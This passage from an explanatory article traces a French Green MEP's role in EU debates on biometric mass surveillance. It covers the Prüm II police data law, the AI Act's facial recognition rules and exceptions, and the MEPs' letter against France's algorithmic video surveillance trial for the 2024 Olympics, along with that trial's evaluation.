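The Dutch Social Democrat Paul Tang supported the deal but shared part of her concern. He spoke of "corrupted databases with biometric data of innocent people" in France and Slovenia, according to the European Parliament's transcript, *Intercâmbio automatizado de dados para efeitos de cooperação policial («Prüm II») (debate)* (2024). He believed that checks by national data protection authorities before the databases were connected would deal with them. The law is weaker than that, because governments carry out the assessment themselves and consult the authority only "where appropriate".

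### From the vote to the router

LIBE had submitted its report in May 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal that November. The Parliament approved it on 8 February 2024, and the Council followed on 26 February, according to Agence Europe. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 5 April, as eucrim's *Spotlight Prüm II Regulation Enters Into Force* reported.

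The router is not yet in use. In September 2025, eu-LISA began work on a first version that could pass on requests but not process biometric data. The agency planned to deliver this version during 2026, according to its *Outlook*. It now expects the system to start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

Face searches will take longer to become available. Countries must make their facial images available within two years of the router starting, which would be by spring 2029 if there are no further delays. The Commission must publish its first evaluation of how police use facial images, with special attention to false matches, only one year after the router starts, when there may be few searches to evaluate.

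## What part did she play in the effort to ban biometric surveillance?

Delbos-Corfield supported the effort to ban biometric surveillance but did not lead it. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky negotiated the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, for the Greens/EFA group. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate who sat with the Greens, led the group's public campaign. Delbos-Corfield argued for a ban in articles, was responsible for a study, and signed a letter against French plans to use AI on security cameras at the 2024 Olympics.

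### Her work in the campaign

Campaigners use the term "biometric mass surveillance" for the indiscriminate monitoring of people through data about their bodies or behaviour. Greens/EFA's *Fighting for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces* called for a ban on cameras that identify people in public, monitor their mood or movements, or follow where they go. The group did not object to unlocking a phone with your face, which compares one face with one stored image, whereas a street camera used to find a suspect has to compare every passer-by with a list.

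Her earliest documented step was an oral question in March 2020 about facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, listed in Parltrack's *8 Oral questions of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD*. Parltrack's *9 Oral questions of Raphaël GLUCKSMANN* includes the same question, so she shared it with Glucksmann, then an MEP in the Socialist group.

She set out her views most fully in June 2021, in a conversation with Laurence Meyer of the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases on digital rights. *Reinforce rights, not racism* (Delbos-Corfield and Meyer, 2021) concentrated on discrimination. Delbos-Corfield cited a study in which commercial software misjudged the gender of more than 34 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with less than 0.8 percent of light-skinned men. These figures don't measure how often police software picks the wrong person, because guessing someone's gender is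 a different task from finding a face on a list.

Meyer had a better argument, which holds even if the software makes no mistakes. London police kept a database of supposed gang members that included many young Black men nobody had accused of a crime. Accurate facial recognition would have helped the police follow them.

Delbos-Corfield also worried about governments with a poor record on the rule of law. She feared that the Hungarian authorities could use the technology against political opponents and marginalised groups. As she had feared, Hungary's March 2025 law against Pride marches allowed police to identify participants by facial recognition. More than 100,000 people still marched in Budapest that June, and the police did not fine them.

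In February 2022 her group, Greens/EFA, published *Impacts of the use of biometric and behavioural mass surveillance technologies* (2022), a study of the effects on human rights, and named her as the only responsible MEP. The jurist Estelle de Marco led the research. The study concluded that governments had not shown that the technology worked, and recommended a ban at least in publicly accessible places. Delbos-Corfield and Breyer were jointly responsible for the launch event, Greens/EFA's *Race to the bottom* (2022).

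In an article published that week, Delbos-Corfield and Breyer warned that the Paris Olympics could make such surveillance normal. They also wrote that 81 percent of the "suspects" flagged by London's facial recognition were innocent. This was misleading because the police never stopped some of those people, so nobody knew whether the alerts for them were wrong. Researchers could confirm only eight of the 42 alerts they examined as correct.

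Her part in the AI Act itself was small, as far as the public record shows. None of her 96 plenary speeches listed by Parltrack was in a debate on the Act. The closest was in an October 2020 joint debate on three reports about AI and three about online services. According to Greens/EFA's *Biometric mass surveillance in Europe*, ten MEPs, including Van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky and Breyer, hosted an event with campaigners on the ban, but she was not among them.

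### The letter to the French National Assembly

In early 2023 the National Assembly was considering a bill on the Olympics. Article 7 of the bill, which is unrelated to the treaty article used against Hungary, allowed a trial of algorithmic video surveillance, software that scans camera images for predefined events, such as a surge in a crowd, and alerts the person watching the screens.

In Greens/EFA's *Vote to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (2023), 41 MEPs asked the Assembly on 17 March to remove the article. Delbos-Corfield was one of seven French Greens who signed. The others included the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, who was one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs on the AI Act, and two members of the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. Nobody from the centre-right EPP signed. The group's page lists only Breyer as responsible, so he probably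 organised the letter.

The MEPs made three main arguments:

- **Chilling effects.** People who fear that software will report "anomalous" behaviour to the police may stop acting freely, including at protests. In the French version, Patrick Breyer's *Votez pour mettre fin à la surveillance biométrique de masse en Europe* (2023), they also warned of a uniform society in which nobody dares to stand out.
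- **Weak evidence of benefit.** Cameras had not prevented violence, so software that analysed their images would not either. Earlier trials had produced little public evidence, and most of it was negative.
- **Conflict with the AI Act.** France was legalising the practice while the Parliament was negotiating a law that might ban it.

They also argued that the measure violated European and international human rights law, and that a democracy adopting it would give repressive governments an excuse to do the same.

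The second argument was the strongest. In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research and found that security cameras modestly reduced crime overall, especially in car parks, but had no significant effect on violence. Software might still help, for instance by spotting a dangerous crush sooner, but it was reasonable to ask the government for evidence.

The fear about "anomalous" behaviour was reasonable at the time, because the bill left it to the government to decide what the software would look for. The government's later decree was narrower. It listed eight events:

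- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles moving against the flow
- people or vehicles in a closed area
- someone on the ground after a fall
- crowd surges
- overcrowding
- fires

The MEPs' letter was part of a wider push. Thirty-eight civil society organisations made much the same case in ARTICLE 19's *Lettre de la société civile aux députés français* (2023). The day before the letter, French Greens in the Assembly proposed deleting the article in *Amendement No 606* (Iordanoff, Chatelain and colleagues, 2023). The Assembly rejected the amendment and passed the bill on 28 March. The Greens did win one small change in committee with *Amendement No CL201* (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, 2023), which required the government to publish its evaluation online.

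### Was it "biometric mass surveillance"?

The French government's main answer to its critics was that the bill ruled out facial recognition. The law of May 2023 does forbid the software to use biometric identification or biometric data, or to link the images automatically with other personal data. A person must decide what to do about each alert. Police could use the software only at sporting, cultural and recreational events that were at particular risk from terrorism or other serious threats to safety. Ministers argued that staff could not watch every screen when large crowds gathered.

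The word "mass" fits because the software analyses everyone in view, whether or not they are suspects. "Biometric" is more doubtful. EU data protection law uses the word for data that can identify a particular person, and a program that finds an abandoned bag or counts a crowd does not need such data. The AI Act's wider definition also covers data about physical and behavioural features that do not identify anyone. That might include software that recognises a person's fall, but would not include software that recognises a fire.

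The MEPs' use of the phrase was consistent with the campaigners' own definition, which included behaviour. But most readers would think of facial recognition, which the bill excluded. In *Protecting Privacy* (2024), Breyer, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak used a more accurate term, writing that France had begun "behavioural mass surveillance". They also wrote that no EU country had a law allowing live facial recognition.

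The distinction also weakens the argument about the AI Act. The MEPs could cite a 2021 resolution in which the Parliament called for a ban on automated analysis of "behavioural signals" in public, but that was a political demand, and the Act did not include the ban.

### What the trial found

The trial ran until 31 March 2025, well beyond the Games. The evaluation committee, led by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux, reported in early 2025 that performance varied with the task, the place and the camera position. The software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas but had more trouble judging crowd density. It was poor at spotting abandoned objects. In one set of 270 alerts about them, 62 percent were false and only 21 alerts were relevant.

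So the MEPs were largely right to doubt the software's benefits, although it was not useless. In a parliamentary question, a member of the Assemblée nationale described the evaluation as mixed, with limited effects on security and significant risks to privacy.

The government wanted to continue the trial, and in 2025 the French parliament voted to extend it until March 2027. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension on 24 April because legislators had added it to a transport security bill that had too little to do with it. The same question attributed the decision to fundamental principles, but the Council did not rule that the surveillance itself was unconstitutional. The government then included a new trial, to run until the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. The Senate approved that bill in June 2025.

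### What became of the ban

The Parliament first called for a ban in October 2021, in a non-binding resolution on AI in policing. The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021).

In June 2023, MEPs adopted their position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Agence Europe, *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*). The position was close to what the campaign wanted, but Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) overstated it as a full ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. Pingen's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (2023) noted an exception for recordings, and Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) distinguished the ban on live facial surveillance from the treatment of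 automated behavioural surveillance. The campaign network EDRi more carefully said that MEPs had banned "most" such uses in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023).

National governments then insisted on exceptions for the police. The final law is much weaker than the Parliament's position:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Banned | Banned for police, except to find certain victims, missing people or suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent an attack or an imminent threat to life |
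| Identification from recordings | Banned, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's permission | Allowed for targeted searches, under the rules for high-risk AI |
| Detecting events without identifying anyone | Not banned | Not banned |

Before police can use live identification, their country must pass a law that allows it. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, and limit the search in time and place. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours.

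For recordings, police generally need approval within 48 hours, but not when they are first trying to identify a suspect from evidence of a crime. The offence does not have to be serious. Patrick Breyer's *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* criticised the removal of the limit to serious offences late in the negotiations.

The case for police use is clearest when a child has just been abducted, because officers have little time and cameras can check far more faces against a photograph than officers can. On the eve of the June 2023 vote, the EPP accused its opponents of refusing to use AI to protect children, catch criminals and prevent terrorism, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*.

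The technology has also improved since Delbos-Corfield and Breyer wrote about London. In 2025 the city's Metropolitan Police reported that it had scanned more than 3 million faces in a year and made 962 arrests, with ten false alerts. That is strong evidence against the claim that facial recognition doesn't work. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is too few cases to prove bias but is consistent with Delbos-Corfield's concern about discrimination.

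Critics of the exceptions object that even a search for one person scans everybody who walks past. Breyer and colleagues pointed out that more than 6,000 people were wanted in 2021 under European Arrest Warrants for the kinds of crime that justify a live search. Police could therefore almost always find a reason to scan somewhere. The limits on time and place are meant to prevent this, but their effect depends on how strictly courts apply them. In *EU*, Amnesty International called the deal a "devastating global precedent" because it did not ban facial recognition completely.

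The restrictions on live identification have applied since February 2025. The rules for recordings were due to follow in August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. In a report by Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, the European Parliament's committees backed a delay, so the rules for recordings probably do not apply yet.

French police have been able to search their criminal records database by face since 2012. The next dispute is over live facial recognition. In the March 2026 edition of *Reconnaissance faciale et contrôle d’identité*, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net called for a total ban on facial recognition, saying the government was increasingly eager to legalise it.
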